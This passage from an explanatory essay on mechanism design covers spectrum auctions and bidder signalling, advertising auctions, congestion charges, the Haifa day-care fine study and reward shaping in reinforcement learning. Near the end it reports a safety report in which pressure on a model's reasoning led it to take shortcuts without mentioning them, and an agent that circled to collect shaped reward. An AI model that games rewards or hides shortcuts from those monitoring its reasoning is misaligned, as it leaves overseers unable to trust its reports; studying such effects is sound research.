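The government switched to first-price auctions. Milgrom points out that this did not guarantee higher prices but stopped the public from seeing how much profit the winners had made. Not all prices were low. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that the country's cellular licences sold for about as much as comparable American ones, after adjusting for demographic differences.

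Milgrom thinks the government made a more serious mistake by selling interchangeable licences in separate, simultaneous auctions. A company that wanted one licence could bid on all seven and risk winning several, or bid on one and risk choosing the one its rivals wanted most. The Totalisator Agency Board bid 401,000 dollars on six licences and won one for 100,000. BCL bid on a single licence and paid twice as much. Honest bidding was no longer a dominant strategy, because bidders couldn't know what a licence was worth to them without knowing what else they would win. The government could have sold the licences together, giving them to the seven highest bidders at the price of the eighth-highest bid. Bidders who wanted only one licence would then have had no reason to bid less than it was worth to them.

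### The simultaneous ascending auction

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had assigned licences by hearings and later by lottery, which drew thousands of speculators with no plans to run a telephone business. Congress authorised auctions in 1993 and asked for "efficient and intensive use" of the spectrum. The FCC adopted a design that Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson had proposed, along with a similar proposal from Preston McAfee. It works as follows:

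1. The FCC offers all the licences at the same time. Each company pays a deposit, which determines its eligibility, the quantity of licences it may bid on.
2. In each round, companies submit sealed bids on any licences they want, within their eligibility.
3. The FCC publishes the highest bid on each licence and sets the minimum for the next round, usually 5 or 10 per cent higher.
4. A company that bids on too little loses eligibility. If it is eligible for 100 units and the rule requires it to be active on 80 per cent of them, but it is active on only 60, its eligibility falls to 60/0.8 = 75.
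5. Bidding on every licence stays open until a round passes with no new bids on any of them. The highest bidders then pay what they bid.

The design lets a company that is outbid on one licence move to a cheaper one, so it doesn't have to guess in advance where competition will be weakest. McAfee had suggested closing bidding on each licence separately once bids on it stopped, which would have limited such switching. Milgrom's activity rule, described in step 4, let the FCC keep bidding open on all the licences without companies waiting for others to reveal their plans.

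Some details of the FCC's auction rules came from other countries' mistakes. Australia had sold satellite television licences without requiring deposits, and bidders entered many bids and then withdrew the highest. McAfee reports that the price of one licence fell from 212 million Australian dollars to 117 million. The FCC required a company that withdrew a bid to pay the difference if the licence later sold for less.

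According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), the 1994 auctions raised about $20 billion, twice the forecast, and governments around the world copied the format. High revenue does not show that the licences went to the right companies. Milgrom's observation that licences that were close substitutes sold for similar prices, unlike those in New Zealand, is better evidence that they did.

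Companies also tried to influence the rules before bidding began. The long-distance carrier MCI lobbied for a single nationwide licence because limits on spectrum holdings would have barred the existing wireless companies from bidding, which might have let MCI buy it cheaply. The FCC sold regional licences instead.

### Signals in the last three digits

Publishing every bid helped companies find the right licences, but it also let them communicate. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studied an auction of 1,479 licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Bidders could enter any whole number of dollars, and some used the last three digits to identify a market.

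USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. McLeod also held the highest bid on a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, at 287,000 dollars. In round 59, USWest bid 313,378 dollars for Waterloo, and McLeod had to raise its bid to 345,000 dollars to get the licence back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest bid 62,378 dollars on another McLeod licence, in Marshalltown. McLeod then gave up on Rochester. Ending both bids in Rochester's market number cost USWest almost nothing and made clear why it was bidding in places it had shown no interest in.

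Cramton and Schwartz found 37 episodes of retaliation in 23,157 bids, 23 of which involved coded digits. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks of licences open to all companies, they paid about $2.50 per person covered, while everyone else paid $4.34. Part of the gap arose because Sprint, which did not signal, paid unusually high prices. After allowing for Sprint's prices and for differences between markets, signalling bidders still paid about $1.36 less per person.

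The government's loss is hard to establish. The auction raised over 2 billion dollars, and Cramton and Schwartz estimated a loss of only 12 to 18 million on the licences that companies won directly by retaliating. They suspect that the threat of retaliation also lowered prices elsewhere, which would explain the larger gap. But the six companies may have paid less for other reasons, and Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence about the bidders' intentions circumstantial.

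The FCC responded by limiting withdrawals and making bidders choose from a short menu of amounts, which ended the use of coded digits. But companies could still retaliate without a code. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe a case from 2006, when the menu was already in use. Cavalier Wireless bid on a Hawaii licence that T-Mobile had held for dozens of rounds. T-Mobile immediately reclaimed it and bid on Cavalier's licence in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile had never bid. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid on Hawaii again.

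The FCC therefore hid bidders' identities until the end of its 2008 auction. Some companies objected that small firms relied on seeing who else was bidding to reassure their lenders about what licences were worth. Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions and concluded that the successive rule changes probably made tacit collusion harder, though the licences and the industry had also changed over the same period.

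### Bidding for less

Bidders can keep prices down without signalling to each other, by asking for less than they want. Cramton and Schwartz give an example with two identical licences and two companies. Each company values a second licence as much as the first, and its value per licence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The price rises from zero until the companies together ask for only two licences.

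Suppose a company values each licence at 60. If both companies immediately settle for one licence, it gets one for nothing and gains 60. To win both, it has to keep bidding until the price reaches its rival's value, which gains it only 36 on average across the rival's possible values. For a company with value *v*, settling gains *v* and bidding for both gains an average of *v*²/100, so settling is never worse. When both companies settle, the auction ends at a price of zero. It would have raised about 67 on average if both had bid for everything they wanted.

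Theory predicted bidders' behaviour well in a 2001 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites. Large bidders reduced their demand in sealed-bid auctions, and did so considerably more in ascending ones. But Milgrom writes that experiments contradicted many of auction theory's most detailed predictions, though they supported several of its broad tendencies. He concluded that designers need experiments and practical judgement as well as proofs.

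The ascending auction also exposes companies to a risk when licences are worth more together than apart. If a company values a pair of licences at 10 and either one alone at nothing, it may win the first for 4 and then find that the price of the second rises above 6. It must then either pay more than 10 in total or keep a licence it cannot use. Allowing bids on whole packages removes this risk, but the FCC had too little time in 1994 to work out the details of a package auction. VCG also accepts package bids, but its revenue can be very low when licences are worth more together.

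In the combinatorial clock auction, which Britain adopted in 2008, prices rise while each company names the package it wants. Companies then submit sealed bids on further packages, and the seller picks the most valuable combination and charges a modified form of the VCG price. According to the Academy, this design removes the risk of winning only part of a package and most of the incentive to reduce demand. However, honest bidding is not a dominant strategy, because a company can sometimes make a rival pay more by bidding on packages it doesn't expect to win.

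### Buying spectrum back from television stations

By the 2010s, much of the spectrum that mobile companies wanted belonged to television stations. In its incentive auction, which opened in March 2016, the FCC bought rights from the stations in one auction and sold the spectrum to wireless companies in another.

In the buying half, the FCC offered each station a high price to give up its frequencies, then lowered the offers round by round. A station could refuse at any point and stay on the air. The FCC kept checking whether it could still find each remaining station a channel free of interference. When it no longer could, that station's price stopped falling and the FCC bought its rights at that price. The owner of a single station therefore did best simply by staying in until the offer fell below what the rights were worth to them. This is Vickrey's argument applied to a seller. It does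 not hold for an owner of several stations, who may gain by keeping one out of the auction so that the FCC has to pay more for the others.

The FCC had to satisfy more than a million constraints to find channels for the stations that stayed on the air. VCG would have required it to find the best possible assignment, and then find another for each winner to calculate that winner's payment. The falling-price design only required it to check whether one more station would fit.

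If the wireless companies' bids did not cover the cost, the FCC reduced the amount of spectrum it was trying to clear and ran both halves again. The auction closed on 30 March 2017. According to the FCC's final figures, quoted in *Incentive Auction Closes* (2017) on Paul Milgrom's website, wireless companies paid 19.8 billion dollars, broadcasters received 10.05 billion, and more than 7 billion went to the Treasury. The FCC also set aside up to 1.75 billion for stations that had to change channels, of which Next TV's *FCC Auction's Biggest TV Station Payout* counted 957. The bids were well below many analysts' forecasts (Fortune, 2017), but the auction moved 84 megahertz to new uses through voluntary sales.

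Auction designers can have interests of their own. Milgrom led the team that designed the incentive auction, and Auctionomics, the company he chairs, supplied some of the software. The Academy notes that critics have questioned the role of academic designers in this auction and that telephone companies were already hiring auction theorists in 1994.

The FCC returned to spectrum auctions in June 2026, when it raised 3.5 billion dollars in 22 rounds (Telecompaper, *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum*). The next sale, of frequencies that satellite operators now use, will start on 27 April 2027. The FCC will compensate the operators for moving (Forrester, 2026, *FCC confirms C-band auction*), which they have told it will cost 4.33 billion dollars (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). The television stations competed to sell, which held down what the FCC paid.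 A company that estimates its own moving costs faces no such competition and has a reason to estimate high.

### Auctions for advertising

Search engines auction the advertising positions on a results page every time somebody searches. In the generalised second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the top position and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next position and pays the third-highest bid, and so on. In practice, search engines also weight bids by the quality of the advertisement.

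The rule is not strategy-proof, although it looks like Vickrey's. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at 10, 8 and 3. If all three bid their true values, A gets the top position, pays 8 per click and gains 100 × (10 − 8) = 200. If A bids 7 instead, it drops to the second position, pays only 3 per click and gains 80 × (10 − 3) = 560. A bidder's bid determines which position it gets, and therefore which price it pays, even though the bid does not set the price of a given position.

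Under VCG, A would pay for the loss it causes the other bidders. Without A, B would get 20 more clicks, worth 160, and C would get 80 clicks, worth 240. A would therefore pay 400 in total, or 4 per click, and gain 600, so it would have no reason to drop to the second position.

The generalised auction can reach the same payments in equilibrium. If B bids 4 while A and C bid honestly, A pays 4 per click, B pays 3, and nobody gains by changing only their own bid. But B is then bidding only half of what a click is worth to it. This is why Yahoo!, which sold search advertising this way, could not simply read advertisers' values from their bids when it set reserve prices.

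Axios' *The importance of the auctions invented by the winners of the Nobel* explains that websites sell most of their display advertising, such as banners, while the page is loading. Several exchanges may each hold an auction for the same space and pass their result on to a final auction. The second-price rule works badly in such a chain. Suppose one exchange receives bids of 10 and 4, and another receives bids of 6 and 5. If each passes on its second-highest bid, the second exchange wins by 5 to 4, and the advertiser who bid 6 gets the space even though another bid 10. If each passes on its highest bid and the winner pays that amount, the advertiser who bid 10 wins.

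Advertisers also had to trust exchanges that could see their bids. In a second-price auction, an exchange could raise the reserve price to just below the highest bid, much like the fake bid Vickrey had warned about. The trick earns the exchange nothing when winners pay their own bids. Several exchanges moved to first-price auctions starting around 2017, and Google followed in 2019.

Advertisers now have to work out how far below their true value to bid, so they use software that estimates their rivals' likely bids from past auctions.

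## When do fines, taxes and bonuses change behaviour as intended?

Competition between bidders sets the price in an auction, but a government that taxes traffic or fines illegal parking has to choose the amount itself. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that the amount should cover the harm a person's choice does to others.

### The Pigouvian tax

Suppose 5,000 commuters can either take a 60-minute train ride or drive. Driving takes 20 minutes on an empty road and one minute more for every 100 cars. Commuters switch to driving as long as it is faster, so 4,000 end up driving. Their trip then also takes 60 minutes, so the road saves nobody any time.

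With 2,000 drivers, the trip would take 40 minutes and each driver would save 20, for a total of 40,000 minutes. This is the largest possible saving. If *t*(*n*) is the travel time with *n* drivers, they save *n*(60 − *t*(*n*)) minutes between them, and one more driver changes that total by

$$60-t(n)-n\,t'(n)$$

A commuter deciding whether to drive considers only their own saving, 60 − *t*(*n*), and ignores the last term, which is the delay they cause everybody else. A Pigouvian tax charges each driver for that delay, calculated at the best level of traffic. Here the delay is 2,000 × 1/100 = 20 minutes, or €2 if commuters value a minute at 10 cents. With a €2 charge, exactly 2,000 people drive.

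Like VCG, the tax charges participants for the loss they cause others. VCG calculates this loss from participants' reports, but a tax authority has to estimate it, and estimates based on current traffic are unreliable. On the untaxed road, each driver causes 40 minutes of delay, but a €4 charge based on that figure would empty the road. An authority that doesn't know the right charge can adjust it and observe the effect, much as the AI Economist does with income tax in simulation.

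The commuters are no better off with the charge. Drivers save 20 minutes and pay exactly what those minutes are worth to them, so the whole gain is the €4,000 of revenue each morning. If some people valued their time more than others, those people would gain directly, but everyone else would benefit only from how the government spent the money.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm set its congestion charge to cut car traffic into and out of the centre by 10 to 15 per cent, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014). From 3 January to 31 July 2006, cameras at 18 points around the inner city recorded each passing car, and the owner paid 10 to 20 kronor (€1 to €2) per crossing, depending on the time of day. The charge applied on weekdays from 6.30 to 18.30, with a maximum of 60 kronor a day. The city then suspended the charge and held a referendum, in which 53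 per cent voted to keep it. It returned in August 2007.

Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, compared traffic in each month with the same month of 2005.

| Period | Charge | Traffic compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | On | −28% |
| March–June 2006 | On | −21% |
| August–December 2006 | Off | −6% to −11% |
| August–December 2007 | On | −19% |
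| January–June 2011 | On | −20% |

Time lost in queues on the main roads into and out of the city fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon. About 24 per cent of car commutes across the boundary disappeared, nearly all because people switched to public transport.

The city had also put on extra buses, but these ran from 2005 until the end of 2006, so they cannot explain why traffic fell in January and rose again in August. Traffic didn't return completely to its old level while the charge was off, perhaps because some drivers had found alternatives they preferred. After adjusting for employment, fuel prices and car ownership, Börjesson and colleagues found reductions in traffic of 21 to 22 per cent in every year from 2006 to 2011.

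Raising Stockholm's congestion charge had less effect than introducing it. In 2016 the city raised the peak charge from €2 to €3.50, and Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, found that drivers responded less to a given percentage increase than they had when the charge was introduced in 2006. One likely reason is that the drivers who minded the cost most had already stopped making the trip by car. The number of company cars crossing the boundary rose by 4 per cent; their drivers benefited from the faster roads while their employers paid the charge.

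Researchers disagree more about whether the benefits justified the cost. In *The Stockholm Toll*, Prud'homme and Kopp (2006) valued the time saved by the remaining drivers at 110 million kronor a year and the environmental benefits at 102 million, and subtracted 66 million for the drivers who had given up their trips. That leaves 146 million, less than the roughly 220 million that Börjesson and Kristoffersson report it cost to run the system in its second year. Eliasson's 2009 cost-benefit analysis found a large surplus.

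### The Haifa day-care experiment

Fines can also increase the behaviour they are meant to discourage. In the best-known case, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 16.00, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents had not arrived. The parents' contract mentioned no consequence for being late.

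For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Parents paid the fine to the owner with their monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the teachers who stayed behind got nothing extra. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

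These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the published figures:

| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 9–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

In the childcare centres that introduced a fine, late pick-ups more than doubled, from roughly one in twenty to one in nine, based on about 34 children per centre. Lateness stayed at the higher level after the fine ended, though most parents still came on time.

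Israelis do respond to fines in other settings. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001), which used data partly from Israel, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. The fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels at the time of the day-care study. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness too.

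### Why did lateness rise?

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations. In the first, parents are selfish and rational but do not know how the manager will react if they are often late. A severe manager would expel a child, while a mild one would at most impose a small fine. Since parents cannot tell which kind they have, they are rarely late. They learn from the fine that the manager is mild. If being late is worth more to a parent than 10 shekels, the parent now comes late whenever it is convenient. Cancelling the fine doesn't make the manager seem any more severe, so lateness stays high.

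In this model, a mild manager would never choose to introduce the fine, because she does better leaving parents in doubt. In Haifa, the researchers chose to introduce it, not the managers. The model also fits the timing. Late pickups dipped to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine and then climbed for several weeks, as if parents were testing whether anything worse would follow.

The other explanation is that the fine replaced a social obligation. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they wanted. Economists call this crowding out, meaning a payment weakens a motive people already had. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm: "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They concluded that their data could not refute either explanation.

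Another of their experiments did give some support for crowding out. People received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and those promised an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. But people may also have taken such a tiny payment as a sign that their answers were worth very little to the experimenters.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) tested the idea more directly in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*. They paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with more work. One group faced no fine for this, one a small fine, and one a fine in proportion to the extra work. The fines went to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups because two effects cancelled out. When there was a fine, people whom a separate measure had classed as considerate of others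 performed worse, while selfish people performed better. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the considerate people performed better. This suggests they had treated the payment to their partner as compensation that entitled them not to do the work.

### Doubts about the day-care data

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the study had taken place as described. In passages that Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the researcher Nick Brown found it odd that the number of children at each centre seemed never to change in 20 weeks. One reader replied that the paper might be giving the number enrolled.

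Gneezy and Rustichini responded to Rubinstein by running the experiment again, in ten centres whose managers had agreed to answer his questions. They report the results of the 18-week study in an unpublished draft, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. Either explanation would predict this, since these families probably had the most to gain from coming late.

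The 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* includes seven centres with a fine, while the published paper includes six. The omitted centre averaged 6.25 late pick-ups a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards, so the fine had no visible effect there. The published paper states that two of the original twelve centres had incomplete records, whereas the draft mentions only one. Including the omitted centre would not change the main result, because average lateness across the seven centres would still have nearly doubled, from 7.8 to 14.9.

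Readers of Gelman's blog also pointed to an online survey in which most people, asked to imagine themselves as the parents, said that a fine would make them come late less often and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. These predictions are weak evidence against what parents did in Haifa. The stronger reason for caution is that both field studies come from the same two researchers and used the same small fine in the same kind of day-care centre.

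### Paying for what can be measured

A bonus can fail even when everyone understands it and their motives stay the same. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly spends 6 hours a week preparing lessons and doesn't mind how the time is divided between test practice and teaching pupils to reason. The teacher would need at least €2 for a seventh hour, €4 for an eighth and €6 for a ninth. The pupils need both kinds of teaching, so let their benefit be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other.

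| Pay | Test practice | Reasoning | Pupils' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 3 hours | 3 hours | 9 |
| €5 bonus per hour of test practice | 8 hours | 0 hours | 0 |
| €5 bonus per hour of either | 4 hours | 4 hours | 16 |

The bonus for test practice makes the teacher work harder, but it also leads them to stop teaching reasoning. If how hard the teacher finds the work depends only on total hours, they will divide their time between the two tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on both. A school that cannot measure reasoning cannot pay for it, so the best bonus for test practice is zero. Holmström and Milgrom used this argument to explain why so many employees receive a fixed salary even though their employers could measure part of what they do.

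This result holds only if the tasks compete for the teacher's time and the neglected one matters to the pupils. If the pupils' benefit were the total number of hours, the bonus for test practice would raise it from 6 to 8. If work on one task made the other easier, a bonus for the first could increase work on both. An employer can also split the job, paying one person by results for the measurable work and another a fixed salary for the rest.

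Stockholm ran into a similar problem when it exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels from the congestion charge. Their share of traffic rose from 3 per cent in 2006 to 15 per cent in 2009, although Eliasson notes that other incentives contributed. But the exemption depended on what fuel a car could use, not on the fuel it used or how much it polluted, so owners of ethanol cars could fill up with petrol and still avoid the charge. The government ended the exemption for newly sold cars in 2009 and for all cars in 2012.

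### Which failures can a rational model represent?

A designer can predict several of these failures by adding to the rational model what its simple version left out. The teacher has a second task, employers pay the charge for Stockholm's company cars, and, in the first explanation of the day-care result, parents are uncertain about the manager. People in these models still maximise their own payoff, so the designer can calculate what they will do.

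Crowding out is harder to predict, although it is easy to model. Suppose guilt makes being late as unpleasant for a parent as losing 30 shekels, and a fine removes the guilt. A fine of 10 shekels then lowers the deterrent from 30 to 10, and only a fine above 30 will reduce lateness. But the designer cannot calculate how strong the guilt is or whether a fine removes it. A fine might even strengthen the motive to cooperate. In Bravo and Squazzoni's experiment, fines too small to affect a selfish person more than tripled the rate of giving. The designer therefore needs evidence about what motivates people and, if Kornhauser and colleagues are right, about how many of them are considerate and who they think receives the money.

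An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations of the day-care result. The managers would first tell parents that no child would ever lose a place because of late pick-ups. If fear of expulsion had kept parents punctual, lateness would then rise, and a fine introduced later would reduce it. If parents had been punctual out of consideration for the teachers, the announcement would change little, and lateness would rise only when the fine began.

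## How does changing the reward signal steer artificial agents?

An engineer who trains an artificial agent specifies the reward that training will push the agent to maximise. The engineer therefore doesn't have to guess at the agent's motives, unlike the day-care managers in Haifa, who could only guess what kept parents punctual.

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to maximize total reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9, so later rewards count for less. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), points out that the trainer has to specify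 only which states are good or bad, and need not know how to reach them. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned from more than a million games against itself, found a better way to play one opening position than the experts had. But learning is slow. When a bicycle falls over, the penalty doesn't identify which of the last few movements caused the fall.

The reward signal steers artificial agents as payments steer bidders in an auction. Unlike an auctioneer, the engineer writes each agent's whole reward, so there are no private values to discover. Rewards also cost no money, so the engineer can add the bonuses that were too expensive in the prisoner's dilemma.

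The agent also cannot refuse to take part, whereas a bidder who dislikes an auction can stay away. The office workers in *smartSDH* (2020), an experiment that used VCG to set the lighting, were somewhere in between, because they could decline to vote but still had to sit in the light that the mechanism chose. The researchers therefore checked whether the mechanism left people worse off than the lighting they would otherwise have had, a test that an engineer training an agent does not have to meet.

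These advantages depend on one engineer controlling all the agents. If competing companies train them, each company writes its own agent's reward, and whoever sets the rules between them must, like an auctioneer, influence participants whose goals someone else has chosen. Even an engineer in full control has to express the aim as a number, and the agent learns from the rewards it receives in training, even if they don't match what the engineer intended.

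### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. At each step it received the angle and motion of the frame and handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds.

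In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that is still learning to balance will hardly ever reach a distant goal by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it. They did not penalise riding away, and the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, according to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

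If the bonus is one point per metre, an agent moving in a circle of radius 30 metres earns about 60 points on the half that approaches a distant goal and loses nothing on the other half. The agent had maximised its reward, but that reward covered only part of what the designers wanted, like the bonus for test practice that led the teacher to stop teaching reasoning.

Penalties can go wrong in a similar way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The pressure reduced mentions of shortcuts by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

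### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Engineers call the practice of adding rewards to guide learning reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The engineer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

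$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The engineer assigns each state a potential, which the agent gains as extra reward on entering the state and loses on leaving it. Ng and his co-authors proved that the best policy with this extra reward is also the best policy without it, whatever potentials the engineer chooses.

To see why, add up the extra rewards along any path *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, discounting each by the time it arrives:

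$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once, equally discounted, with a minus sign, so all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state. If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(*s*₀), and the ranking of policies does not change.

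A loop of two states shows how a potential differs from an ordinary bonus. The agent starts in A and can move only to B. From B it can return to A or go on to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9. To encourage progress, an engineer could either add a reward of 3 to every move from A to B, or give B a potential of 3 and the other states a potential of 0.

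| Total discounted reward from A | No addition | Bonus of 3 for moving to B | Potential of 3 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight to the goal | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Circling forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

Circling is the best policy under the plain bonus. With the potential, the agent gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 by moving to B and loses 3 one step later by moving back. Discounting reduces that loss to 2.7, so each lap adds nothing.

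If the engineer left γ out of the formula and gave B a potential of 30, each lap would earn 30 and then lose only 27 after discounting. Circling would again be worth 15.8, compared with 12 for going to the goal.

Ng and his co-authors also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other kind of change is safe in general. Any other addition makes a worse policy look best in at least one task. An engineer who knows the task well may still be able to use such an addition safely.

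A good potential leaves the best policy unchanged but makes it much easier to find. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the most the agent can earn from there. In the loop, that is 9 for A and 10 for B. Moving from A to B and from B to the goal then each earn a total reward of 0, while moving back to A earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. This penalty comes at once, so the agent can discover its mistake without first reaching the goal. An engineer who could calculate these numbers exactly would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can help. For a robot that crosses a grid with moves that succeed 80 per cent of the time, Ng and his co-authors used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

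### Shaping a group

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the theorem to this case. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, the same cancellation means that shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of each of the remaining agent's policies, so its best response does not change. A set of policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium with shaping exactly when it is one without shaping, no matter how many agents receive the extra reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse, that any shaping reward of another form can change the equilibria in some game.

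But a group can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one it reaches. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents pick one of two actions, and they get 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. Both the safe branch and matching on the risky branch are equilibria.

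Devlin and Kudenko ran each version of the game 100 times. Without shaping, the agents settled on matching in 72 per cent of runs. When the potential was highest for matching, they did so in every run, and after 2,000 rounds they were already more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became. When the potential was highest for mismatching, they never settled on matching and took the safe branch instead. They did not settle on mismatching because it is not an equilibrium. Presumably they mismatched so often early on that they learned to avoid the risky branch before they learned to match.

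Shaping has this effect because it works like a set of initial beliefs. Eric Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly as if it had started by expecting Φ(*s*) more reward from each state *s*. Devlin and Kudenko showed that this still holds in groups. A single agent that can keep exploring will eventually correct a bad starting belief, but a group may settle on an equilibrium where no agent has a reason to explore further.

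Monderer and Tennenholtz's promises to the users of the two lines also selected one equilibrium among several. Those users worked out the consequences in advance, whereas learning agents need many rounds of experience.

### Paying each agent for its contribution

Engineers often want a group of agents to maximise a single result, such as the traffic that a network carries. If every agent receives that result as its reward, their interests coincide, but each agent gets very little information about its own contribution. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio, because the actions of so many other agents also affect the result.

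David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a remedy in a 1999 report, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. Each agent receives the group's result minus the result the group would have had without it:

$$D_i=G(z)-G(z_{-i})$$

*G* is the group's result, *z* is all the agents' actions, and *z* with the subscript −*i* is those actions without agent *i*'s. Wolpert and Tumer called this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which an angel shows a man the world as it would be had he never been born. The usual name today is the difference reward.

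Suppose three robots each choose one of three sites to search. Site X is worth 10 to the group, Y is worth 6 and Z is worth 3. A second robot at the same site adds nothing.

| Sites the robots choose | Group's result | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|
| X, X, X | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| X, X, Y | 16 | 0, 0, 6 |
| X, Y, Z | 19 | 10, 6, 3 |

If robots at the same site split its value, they would stop at the second row, because each robot at X would get 5, more than the 3 it could earn alone at Z. With difference rewards, each robot at X gets 0, because the group would lose nothing if one of them were removed, so one gains 3 by moving to Z. Whenever a site is empty, some robot is redundant and gains by moving there, so the robots are in equilibrium only when they cover all three sites.

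The group's result without an agent does not depend on that agent's action. If the agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its difference reward and the group's result therefore change by the same amount. Rewarding every robot with the group's result also has this property, but that signal is easier to misread. Suppose a robot moves from X to Z while the robot at Y moves to X. The group's result falls from 16 to 13, which makes the move to Z look like a mistake, but the first robot's difference reward rises from 0 to 3. The difference reward also needs less information in some cases. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that rewarding every router with a network's total throughput means sending that figure to all of them at every step.

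A group trained with difference rewards can still miss the best outcome. Suppose each of the three robots can do a small job worth 1, or two of them together can open a vault worth 10. If all three are doing small jobs, the group gets 3. A robot that goes to the vault alone reduces the total to 2 and lowers its own reward, so the group can get stuck doing small jobs. The best outcome is still an equilibrium, and a well-chosen potential could steer the robots towards it.

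### The same idea as a VCG payment

Once a VCG participant has paid for the loss they cause the others, they are left with

$$v_i(x^*)-p_i=\sum_{j}v_j(x^*)-\max_x\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x)$$

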